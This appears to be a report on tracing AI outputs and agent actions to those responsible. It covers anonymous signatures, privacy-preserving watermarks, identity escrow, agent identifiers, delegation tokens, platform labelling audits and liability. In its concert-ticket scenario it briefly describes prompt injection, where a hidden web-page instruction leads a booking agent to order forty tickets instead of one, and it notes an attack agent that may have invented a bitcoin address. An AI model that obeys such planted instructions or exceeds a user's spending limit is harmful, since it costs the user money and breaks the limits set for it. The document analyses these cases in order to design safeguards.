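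The zero-knowledge method works with existing certificates. The photographer signs in the normal way, and software replaces the signature with a proof that the picture was signed with a valid certificate from a trusted authority. The proof doesn't reveal the certificate's serial number or public key. It can also hide which authority issued the certificate and show only that the authority belongs to a trusted group. This could help the human rights organisation in WITNESS's scenario, which was identified by its tool's signature. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of BBS, but existing C2PA readers can't process the anonymous version of the file.

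The stronger designs make it harder to deal with a dishonest signer. If one of an agency's photographers signed a staged picture, the agency would know that the signer was in its network, but it couldn't use the signature to find out who it was. An anonymous signature also doesn't hide a photograph's location, camera details or subject. If the picture came from a city where the agency had only two photographers, the agency's name would narrow the signer down to those two.

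### Counting AI texts without identifying any

Sometimes it is enough to know what share of texts came from an AI system, without knowing which ones. A university might want only this figure for its students' essays. Survey researchers have long used a method called randomised response to estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without identifying who engages in it.

Suppose each student secretly tosses two coins before answering the question "Did a chatbot write your essay?" If both land heads, the student gives the opposite of the true answer. Otherwise the student answers truthfully, so each answer is true with probability 3/4. If 20% of the students used a chatbot, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.20 × 3/4 + 0.80 × 1/4 = 35%. The university can work backwards from 35% to 20%, but it can't tell which answers are true, because on average 20 of every 35 students who say yes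 did not use a chatbot.

Local differential privacy defines this protection precisely. It is "local" because each person randomizes their answer before anyone collects it. It requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely from someone who used a chatbot as from someone who didn't, or the reverse. In the coin example, the ratio is 3/4 to 1/4, or 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but makes the estimate less accurate.

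*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) applies the idea to watermarks. Ordinary red-green watermarks colour every token, so the evidence builds up as a text gets longer. Han and Hashimoto instead give the whole response one colour. A secret key makes about half of all possible texts green and the other half red. If the model writes a green response, the user gets it. If the response is red, the user gets it with probability e^(−ε), which is about 37% when ε is 1. Otherwise, the model writes another.

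At that setting, about 73% of the model's responses are green, compared with 50% of other texts. If 20% of the essays came from the model, a green result for one essay would raise the chance that the model wrote it to only about 27%. But the university can estimate the share of AI text in a large collection, because the green share rises by about 2.3 percentage points for every ten percentage points of AI text.

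The researchers tested this on mixtures of 2,000 web texts with known shares of AI text:

| Privacy setting (ε) | Average bias, in percentage points | Range containing 90% of estimates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | about ±7.2 |
| 2 | 0.37 | about ±4.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | about ±3.1 |

The estimates were right on average, but a single estimate could be several percentage points off even with 2,000 texts. That is accurate enough to distinguish 20% from 40%, but not 3% from 6%. Errors were larger for smaller collections. With 100 essays on the same question and ε at 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 percentage points. Estimates for programming answers were less accurate, partly because the model had fewer ways to write them. At ε = 1, the model had to write about 1.5 responses for each one it delivered.

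Editing is a serious weakness, because changing one word gives the whole text a new, random colour. The university would therefore underestimate AI use if many students corrected their essays. The privacy guarantee also weakens for people who use the model often, as Han and Hashimoto acknowledge. If someone publishes 50 unedited responses with ε set to 1, about 37 of them should be green. A set of 50 texts written without the model would include at least 37 green ones less than once in a thousand times.

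This watermark hides more than a shared key does, because a reader can't be confident that a particular text came from an AI system. That also means it can't help a fact-checker assess a suspicious letter or the police investigate a scam. It probably wouldn't satisfy the EU's marking duty by itself, since Article 50(2) requires outputs to be detectable as artificial.

### Identities that open only with a court order

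Identity escrow would keep a link between an output and a customer, but no organisation could use it alone. The provider could put a random number in each mark and store the matching account number in encrypted form. A court, the provider and an independent privacy regulator would each hold a share of the decryption key. In the simplest version, the shares are three secret numbers that add up to the key. Two of them are chosen at random, so any two shares reveal nothing about the key.

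The case for escrow is strongest when someone has suffered serious harm. A woman who finds sexual deepfakes of herself could ask a judge to identify the account that made them, which would give her a way to get a name that Finland failed to give the boy in *K.U.* The judge could weigh her interests against the user's anonymity, as the European Court of Human Rights required in the case about Der Standard's commenters. The provider's employees couldn't look up customers out of curiosity, and police couldn't search thousands of outputs unless the court and the regulator took part.

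If the organisations combine their shares to rebuild the key, whoever receives it can open every account number, even after the investigation ends. A safer system would let each organisation apply its share to a single encrypted entry, so that a court order revealed one account and the complete key never existed in one place. Escrow would be pointless if the provider kept chat histories that its staff could search, so the provider would have to delete those histories or encrypt them too.

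The main objection to escrow is that it would create the capability to identify people, with safeguards that depend on institutions that can change. A government that controls the courts and the regulator, and can threaten the company, could obtain all three shares. It could then identify people from things they wrote years earlier, when the rules were different. Escrow would also not help the news agency in Paquin's example, which wants to be unable to identify its photographers so that nobody can force it to.

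Splitting the key between countries would make it harder for one government to obtain every share, but it would also delay help for victims. Escrow is easier to justify for realistic sexual images of real people than for ordinary text, because victims of such images may have no other way to find the person responsible. Escrowing text would require encrypted entries even for a homework essay or a translated complaint about a minister, which hardly anyone would ever have a good reason to open.

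## How could an AI agent's actions be traced to those behind it?

An AI agent carries out tasks such as buying things, sending emails or changing files for someone, with little supervision. Watermarks and signed file records can help trace what an agent writes or draws, but a purchase, a login or a deleted file has no wording or pixels to carry a mark. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover web requests, browser actions or messages that only other agents read, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July. To trace such actions, investigators need an identifier that travels with the agent's request, or a log of what the agent did.

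### One ticket, two agents

Suppose Ines asks her AI assistant to buy one ticket for Friday's concert for no more than €80. The assistant passes the job to a booking agent that another company runs. The booking agent opens a ticket shop's website, fills in the order and pays with Ines's card. The next day, Ines finds a charge for forty tickets.

She may have asked for forty and changed her mind. The assistant may have garbled her request, or the booking agent may have malfunctioned. Someone may also have hidden an instruction in a web page that the booking agent read, an attack called prompt injection. Each party holds only part of the evidence:

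| Who | What they can see now | What agent identifiers and delegation tokens could add |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | the order, Ines's name and email, an internet address | the booking company's name, and permission for one ticket at up to €80 |
| Payment firm | the card, the amount and the shop | that an agent placed the order, and the spending limit |
| Booking agent's company | the assistant's request and its own agent's steps | which assistant session sent the request, and the limit Ines set |
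| Assistant's company | Ines's account, her conversation and the request it passed on | a receipt for what the booking agent did |
| Ines | her chat and her bank statement | every agent that used her permission |

The shop can already find Ines because she gave a name and a card, but it can't easily tell that an agent placed the order, let alone which agent went wrong. Anonymous AI-written text usually poses the opposite problem, since a watermark may reveal the company but not the user.

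### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation with one user. Two customers of the same booking agent would have different instances, and perhaps only one of them has read the page with the hidden instruction. The identifier combines a code for the system, which all its instances share, with a code for the instance. It can link to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created.

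Existing identifiers don't work well for tracing an agent's actions to those behind it. An API token, the key that lets a program use an online service, usually identifies a customer or device only at that service, so it can't identify an agent across services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an IP address may not reliably identify a particular instance of an agent.

The links between agents matter most when one agent creates others. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone service records each sub-agent's identifier with its calls. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the AI companies, with a warrant if needed, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user by tracing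 internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time.

An identifier is useful evidence only if it is hard to fake. An encrypted connection stops outsiders from altering it in transit, and a provider's digital signature makes an invented one detectable. Someone could still copy a genuine identifier onto a different agent, so the software also has to bind it cryptographically to what the agent sends.

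### Signing web requests

A working group at the IETF is developing a way for agents to sign their requests to websites, called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. They work at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and at Google. In the ticket example, it would work like this:

1. The booking company creates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
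2. When the agent contacts the shop, its software adds three lines to the request. One gives the booking company's web address, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the last holds the signature.
3. The shop's server fetches the public key from the booking company's site and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

Websites now recognise most bots by their internet address or the name they send with each request. Anyone can copy the name, and customers of a cloud service may share or inherit addresses. A signature is much better evidence, but it shows only that the signer held a key published at the booking company's web address. It doesn't show whether the company is honest, the agent is harmless or Ines approved the order.

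The signature may not even show what the agent ordered. At a minimum, it covers the shop's domain, the signer's web address and details such as the expiry time. Anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and their sample signature lasts just over three hours. An agent can also sign the exact page address, but the details of an order are normally in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a hash of it. In the dispute over the forty tickets, a valid signature might therefore prove that the booking agent contacted the shop without proving how many tickets it ordered.

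Another weakness is that the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The booking company can delete the key from its website, but shops will keep accepting it until they refresh their own copies.

Meunier and Major deliberately leave out the user, warning that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. They recommend keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. A request signed with such a key resembles a watermark that all of a provider's customers share, and only the company's own records can link the request to Ines.

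### Showing who gave permission

Agents often act by impersonating their users, for example by operating a website through a browser as the user would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the website can't detect this, so its records can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one app read your calendar in another, already lets users grant limited permission. But *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes someone is present to consent and that the permission goes directly from one app to one service. Ines may be asleep when the tickets go on sale, and her permission has to pass through two agents. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's login token or giving it a key with very broad powers, and in both cases the records no longer show clearly who did what.

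An "on-behalf-of" token fixes part of this by naming the user in one field and the agent in another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version. Ines signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token about her. Her agent has its own token, with its identifier and perhaps a description of what it can't do. Ines then signs a delegation token that contains hashes of both tokens, the limit of one ticket and €80, and an expiry time. Nobody can move her permission to another agent, because that agent's token would produce a different hash.

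If the shop checked these delegation tokens, it would reject an order for forty tickets, and no one would have to trace it. This may be the best argument for the tokens, since Ines would rather avoid the charge than find out which company caused it.

Her permission still has to reach the booking agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extending a common login standard so that the shop would check every step in the chain, and no agent could pass on more permission than it had. The assistant could let the booking agent spend €80 on a ticket, but not €800. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a job should restate the limits in a form that software can check. The user or agent that sent the job would approve that version, and the receiving agent would return a record of what it did.

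Software can check a price limit, but Ines may also have asked for "good seats", which is harder to define as a rule. South and colleagues argue that plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to enforce on their own, and recommend fixed rules about which accounts, files and services an agent may use. The agent could ask Ines about anything those rules don't settle. *AI Identity* describes a protocol called CIBA that would let her approve the request on her phone while the agent runs elsewhere. If the agent asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

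### Keeping a log

Establishing what each agent did requires a log, because a delegation token shows only what Ines allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain, including each agent's actions, the messages between agents, their intermediate outputs and the relevant context.

With such logs, an investigator could see that the assistant passed on a request for one ticket and that the booking agent changed the quantity just after reading a particular page. That would make prompt injection the likely explanation. But the two companies hold separate logs, so someone has to match them, which is much easier if both logs contain the same identifier for the job. Each company has an interest in blaming the other. A signed receipt that the assistant's company already holds would make it harder for the booking company to change its account of what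 happened.

When an agent deletes a file on its own company's server, the log may be the only evidence, because no outside website receives a request. If ten copies of the same coding agent shared one login on that server, the log would show that the login deleted the file, but not which copy did it or whose instructions it was following. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

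A log this detailed also records personal information about the user. Ines's log would contain her conversation, her card limit and her plans for Friday, and the authorities that now ask chatbot companies for conversations could ask for the log too.

### Where the trail breaks

A company can link a sub-agent to its parent only if it knows about both. Chan and colleagues note that a user can copy one agent's history by hand into a new session, which removes the link. Users can also write a program that combines the answers of two agents hosted by different companies, and neither company would know that the combined agent exists. A company could look for hidden links by comparing what the same customer types in different sessions. Chan and colleagues think a search this invasive may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

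Shared credentials make agents hard to tell apart, even when nobody is trying to hide. If twelve agents in an accounts department use one key to the payment system, the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives agents only references to them. If each agent had its own reference, the vault could record which agent made each payment.

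Identifiers can be stolen or lent. An attacker's agent might send spam under the identifier of an innocent user, who may lack the expertise to show that the system made a mistake. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. Someone can also use an identified agent to buy an item for a person whom the shop would have refused.

An agent is hardest to trace when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there may be no provider to issue an identifier or keep a log. The owner can publish a key on a personal website and sign the agent's requests. But as Meunier and Major acknowledge, the owner can also abandon that address and set up another. Their protocol is meant for honest owners who want websites to recognise their agents.

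Most web requests still have no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. An unsigned request might come from a person, an ordinary program or an agent whose owner wants to avoid being traced.

### What was in place by late 2026

Much of this was still being drafted or proposed. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to judge whether agent identity systems would work at scale. Web Bot Auth was still a working draft in September 2026. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose adding a public card on which an agent's operator would state its identity, purpose, keys and how many requests to expect.

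The US standards agency NIST began with a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, control what they may do, audit them, and prevent anyone from later denying an action. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. A project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned. NIST staff have also written blog posts about this work, most recently Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

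In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for AI agents and said that the US government had no unified system for identifying its own agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Companies have moved faster than the standards bodies. Mastercard and Visa announced schemes for agent payments in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for use by a registered agent, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests much like those of Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests the same year. In Ines's case, the shop and the payment firm could use schemes like these to learn that an agent was buying the tickets, though not necessarily that a second agent had sent it. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026)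 describes further work on ways to verify agents and get a human's approval. This work involves GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers; the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards; and iProov, which verifies people's faces.

### What the EU expects of agents

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines add that agents should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, it should design the agent to disclose itself whenever an encounter is reasonably likely.

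The booking agent probably wouldn't have to disclose anything when filling in an automated order form, because it wouldn't be interacting with a person. If it emailed a clerk at the box office, it would have to say that it was an AI system acting for Ines. The guidelines suggest that agents could prove such things with the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store signed statements about who an agent is and what it may do.

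This is one of the few places where EU transparency rules concern the user's identity and not just the AI system. Identifying the user makes sense for a contract, since the clerk needs to know who is buying, but much less sense when a whistleblower asks an agent to write to a newspaper. The wording doesn't settle whether a pseudonym would be enough. The Article itself mentions only the AI system, and guidelines can't add to the law, so a court might reject the broader reading.

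### Following a person through their agent

A lasting agent identifier could let businesses track the agent's user, as cookies do. Suppose Ines's assistant uses the same identifier to buy the concert ticket, order medicine and ask a clinic about appointments. If the three businesses compare records, they can connect the visits and use the name on the ticket to link them all to her. Ines can't change the identifier as easily as she can delete a browser cookie, because her assistant's company signs it and shops insist on seeing it.

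Using a new identifier for each conversation would limit this, but some personal assistants may run as one instance for months. Chan and colleagues also tentatively suggest that a conversation should keep its identifier when the user reopens it, because past incidents may still be relevant. That would help an investigator, but it would also give advertisers a longer record of the user's activity. Linking parent and child agents would have a similar effect, because Ines's sub-agents could all be traced to the same assistant.

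The consequences could go beyond tracking. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some users away. Advertisers or political groups could also target a particular person's agent and try to influence what it recommends.

The firms that check identifiers may learn even more than the shops. In the design by South and colleagues, the identity provider takes part in each login, so it can see which services Ines's agent uses and build a profile of her. They suggest that the provider could give each shop a different pseudonym for her, which would stop the shops from comparing identifiers but wouldn't hide anything from the provider. They also suggest that her agent could hold a signed credential and show each shop only the facts it needs, without contacting the provider each time. Developers would then have to rebuild functions that today's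 login systems have, such as cancelling a permission.

These firms could also decide whose agents may use the web. Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone's approval, since any website owner can publish a key on their own site. But a shop may leave the checking to a company that handles traffic for thousands of sites. If that company blocked unsigned agents or accepted only those on its own list, someone with a self-hosted agent could lose access to all those sites at once. Chan and colleagues worry that such users would have to switch to a hosted service, whose provider would hold their records. They recommend trying identifiers mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and still letting agents without them use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. They also suggest a free, automated service that would issue identifiers to self-hosted agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt,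 which issues website certificates.

### How much does the shop need to know?

Often the shop only needs to stop abuse, which it can do without an identifier that tracks Ines everywhere. Suppose the shop allows four tickets per person, and a tout sends forty agents to buy four each.

If the agents' signatures identify only the booking company, the tout's orders look like those of forty separate customers. The shop can complain to the company or block all of its agents, but blocking them would also shut out Ines.

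A per-site pseudonym is more precise. An identity provider can compute one by hashing an account's secret with the shop's name. Ines would have the same pseudonym whenever her agent visited this shop, and an unrelated one at the pharmacy. The shop could block the tout's pseudonym without affecting anyone else, though a tout with forty accounts would have forty pseudonyms to block.

A personhood credential deals with that problem. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and the holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing which one, for example with a zero-knowledge proof. If the credential also gives its holder one pseudonym per site, all forty agents would share the tout's pseudonym and could buy only four tickets between them. South and colleagues suggest combining such credentials with delegation tokens, so that websites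 meant for humans could admit agents that represent verified people.

| Identifier | What the shop learns | Can two sites match it? | Who could connect it to Ines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting agent identifier | the same agent, on every site | yes | the provider, or any site that knows her name |
| Provider-only signature | which company runs the agent | only to that company | the provider, through its logs |
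| Per-site pseudonym | the same customer has returned | no | the identity provider |
| Personhood credential with per-site pseudonym | one real person is behind the agent | no | ideally nobody, from the credential alone |

Personhood credentials also have drawbacks. The issuer decides who counts as a person, and people without the right documents may not get a credential. A tout could pay to use other people's credentials. A credential also doesn't identify the AI system, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the shop would still need a signature to know which company's agent had malfunctioned.

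None of these identifiers would make Ines anonymous to the shop while she pays with a card in her own name. They would protect her more when an agent reads a website, posts a comment or asks a question for her, because she may not otherwise have to tell the site who she is.

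## Does traceability make anyone answerable for misuse?

Traceability could deter people from misusing AI, help investigators find those who do, or make a provider pay compensation or change its product. There is good evidence that providers can find abusive accounts, but they have mostly used account records to do it, not marks. There is little evidence that traceability deters misuse. The EU and California marking laws also do little to make providers pay for misuse, because they penalise a provider for leaving out a mark, not for what a customer does with a correctly marked picture.

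### Do platforms show the marks?

A mark that nobody sees is unlikely to deter someone from posting a fake. Few viewers run a detector, so most depend on the platform to read the mark and display a label.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. In a similar test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* in September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms and checked them a day later.

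| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March test | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram may have improved, but the tests used different AI tools, and Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the result. Results varied even for a single tool. According to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. Missing marks can explain only a few of the failures in their test, because 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark.

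The rate was lower for deepfakes that other people had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The people who posted the rest may have removed the marks or used tools that don't add any. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. An earlier audit by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and 23% of that on Instagram, though the Instagram figure came from only 13 posts.

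Some labels are also hard to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 40% of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description. When they downloaded their test files again, most of the original marks were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still recognise their own companies' marks. A fact-checker might therefore trace a picture to one of those two companies even if the platform hadn't labelled it.

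None of these audits measured whether labels discourage misuse. Labels may make creators less willing to disclose that they used AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with AI labels attracted less engagement, which gives a creator who wants an audience a reason to remove the mark.

### How providers have found abusive accounts

OpenAI's threat reports are among the most detailed public accounts of how a provider finds abuse. By October 2025, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years (OpenAI, 2025). The investigations in these reports relied on what people typed, how they connected and what they did elsewhere.

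OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and asked for comments in English. One group asked for comments in which supposed Americans complained that data centres had raised their electricity bills. Its operators also uploaded work reports explaining how they kept fake social media accounts from being detected. OpenAI matched the generated comments and pictures to posts on X.

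Other abusers were even less careful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some workers in a romance scam targeting Indonesian men asked ChatGPT for tax advice, giving their occupation as "scammer", and pasted in their messages to victims. The same report found that six posts from six X accounts matched one batch of comments generated by a single ChatGPT account, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. In a phishing case, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send the phishing messages.

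Watermarks played no part in these accounts, but few providers were marking text at the time, so this doesn't show that watermarks are useless. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies and found that only Google was watermarking text. OpenAI also started with a suspicious user account and looked for its posts, whereas a watermark would help more when an investigator has a suspicious post and doesn't know which company to ask.

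OpenAI couldn't always tell who was behind an account it had found. The second Chinese group used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution its members worked for. OpenAI usually bans the accounts and, where appropriate, shares what it has learned with others. Banned operators may return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban.

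### Determined attackers can go elsewhere

The threat of being traced can also push people towards tools that are harder to trace. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The status reports also described a wider programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the programme's own computers.

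Hackers have similar options. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined software designed for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

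With an open model, there may be no provider to ask. If an attacker buys access to a provider's system from a reseller, the account belongs to the reseller or to someone whose login the reseller stole. Even a perfect account identifier would point to the wrong person, and police would need the reseller's records to trace the attacker.

AI can also remove older clues to an attacker's identity. Security analysts often recognise a group by the malicious software it reuses, but some told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build new software for each target.

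Tracing has a selection problem when attackers are more likely than harmless users to move to open models. Suppose a provider can trace 1,000 anonymous users, ten of whom are attackers, and eight of the attackers move to open models. The provider can now trace only two of the attackers, but the anonymity of the 990 harmless users is as exposed as before.

### Careless and high-volume abuse

Many abusers don't take even simple precautions against tracing, so the option to avoid it doesn't protect them. The Chinese operators who attacked American AI policy used ChatGPT, although the programme described in February favoured Chinese models that they could have run themselves. OpenAI says it can't tell why. Perhaps ChatGPT was more convenient or wrote better English.

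Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes similar carelessness among people who use AI for hacking. Researchers found exposed servers, as well as prompts left in malicious software. In one extortion attack, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds, but the AI may have made up the bitcoin address in the case.

The NCSC also found that attacks by AI agents are "noisy", because the agents try many things quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's warning that future tools may be stealthier. The noise mainly helps a target notice and block an attack, but doesn't necessarily show who is behind it.

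For text, high volume can make a weak watermark much easier to detect. In the one-round tournament, watermarked text scores 0.6 on average instead of 0.5. If the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, a detector can score about 36 tokens of a 40-token comment. The comment's expected z-score is only 1.2, too low to distinguish it from chance. If an investigator scores 100 such comments together, the expected z-score rises to 12. If people wrote half of those comments themselves, it is still about 6.

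The investigator has to choose the comments for a reason other than their watermark scores, such as that new accounts posted them within minutes of each other. Picking the 100 highest-scoring comments would make almost any large collection look watermarked.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a proposal published in August 2026, argues that watermarks can be useful even if people can remove them, because removing them takes effort. That effort may discourage someone who sends thousands of messages and earns very little from each, but it would matter less to an attacker who expects a large ransom. The proposal includes no measurements of how much misuse this prevents.

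### Oversight without identifying anyone

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* mainly proposes using watermarks to measure how much AI content a whole collection contains, instead of relying on them to judge individual items. This is similar to how health officials test wastewater to follow a disease through a town without testing each resident. A university with that measurement could change how it sets assignments without accusing any student.

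Estimating the share of posts that carry a provider's mark takes only one key for all of the provider's customers. Suppose a detector catches 57% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and it flags 1,220 of 10,000 posts, or 12.2%. If s is the share of marked posts, then 0.57s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.122, so s is 20%. This estimate allows for the detector's many mistakes about individual posts.

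The estimate is correct only if the error rates are right. If people had edited their posts enough to cut the detection rate to 40%, the same 12.2% flagged would mean that nearly 29% of the posts came from the provider's system. So the researchers would have to measure the detection rate on posts that people had edited in typical ways.

They would also need a representative sample, which often only the platform can supply. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* suggests that a music streaming service might want such figures to decide how to recommend songs and pay artists. Platforms might also object less to publishing totals than to labelling every item, and creators would have less reason to remove marks if nobody used them to punish individuals. These predictions are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

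A regulator could apply the method to scam emails that victims have reported. If one company's mark appeared far more often than its market share would suggest, the regulator could ask that company about its safeguards without learning any customer's name. But the selection problem would distort this comparison too, because scammers who used open models would be missing from the figures, so the companies that marked their output best could look worse than those that didn't mark it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* also warns that watermarks could make policymakers complacent, since measuring AI content doesn't settle what to do about it.

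### Who would pay for an agent's mistake?

With AI agents, the question is often who should pay, even when everyone knows who the user is. Ines asked for one concert ticket at up to €80 and got forty. If each cost €80, the extra 39 cost her €3,120. Who must bear that loss depends largely on contracts and ordinary liability law, but the agents' records could establish the facts.

| Who | Why they might have to pay | What could help prove it |
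|---|---|---|
| Ines, the user | she asked for forty tickets or approved the order | her conversation and signed spending limit |
| Assistant's company | its agent changed "one" to "forty" | the request it passed on |
| Booking company | its agent malfunctioned or obeyed a hidden instruction | the agent's log |
| Shop | it received the limit and ignored it | the delegation token and the order |

An identifier alone would show only that the booking company's agent had contacted the shop. Even with a complete log, a court would have to decide how much protection against hidden instructions the company should reasonably have given its agent.

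A deployer can be liable for an AI system that another company built. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so nothing had to be traced. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice, whereas Ines's agents spent her money.

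Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm, and logs would matter in that dispute.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Ines recover her €3,120.

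It could help her if an agent deleted her family photographs. She would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, which would be hard without the company's log. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence it held. If the company refused, the court would presume that the agent was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

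A company that kept no logs would have nothing to disclose, which might reward poor record-keeping. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect when a case is so technically complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. It also prevents a company from reducing its liability just because someone else contributed to the harm. If poor security made the booking agent defective, the company couldn't avoid paying by blaming whoever hid the instruction.

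The directive is less useful to someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. It covers a diagnosed psychological illness but not the invasion of privacy itself, and the victim would have to show that the image generator was defective. A watermark could prove which company's generator made the picture, but the victim would still have to prove that the generator lacked safeguards it should have had. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the picture was made with such a model, there might be no provider that could identify the user or that had to pay compensation.

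### How an accused person could respond

Wrongful attribution can harm someone long before a court considers the evidence, and it often starts with a platform's label. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* reports that Meta changed its labelling policy after people complained that real photographs with minor AI retouching had the same label as wholly generated pictures. Those photographs did involve AI, but the label misled viewers about how much.

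*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered a way to appeal when they mislabelled human work as AI-generated. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube lets creators remove some labels applied by its new internal detection system, but not labels based on signals it considers more reliable. That is reasonable if those signals are usually right, but it leaves a creator whose work carries a forged or misleading mark worse off than one whose work the detection software wrongly flagged.

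A person accused on the basis of a detector result should ask for the exact item tested, the threshold used, and the false-positive rate on similar material. They should also ask whether the result applies to the whole text or only part of it.

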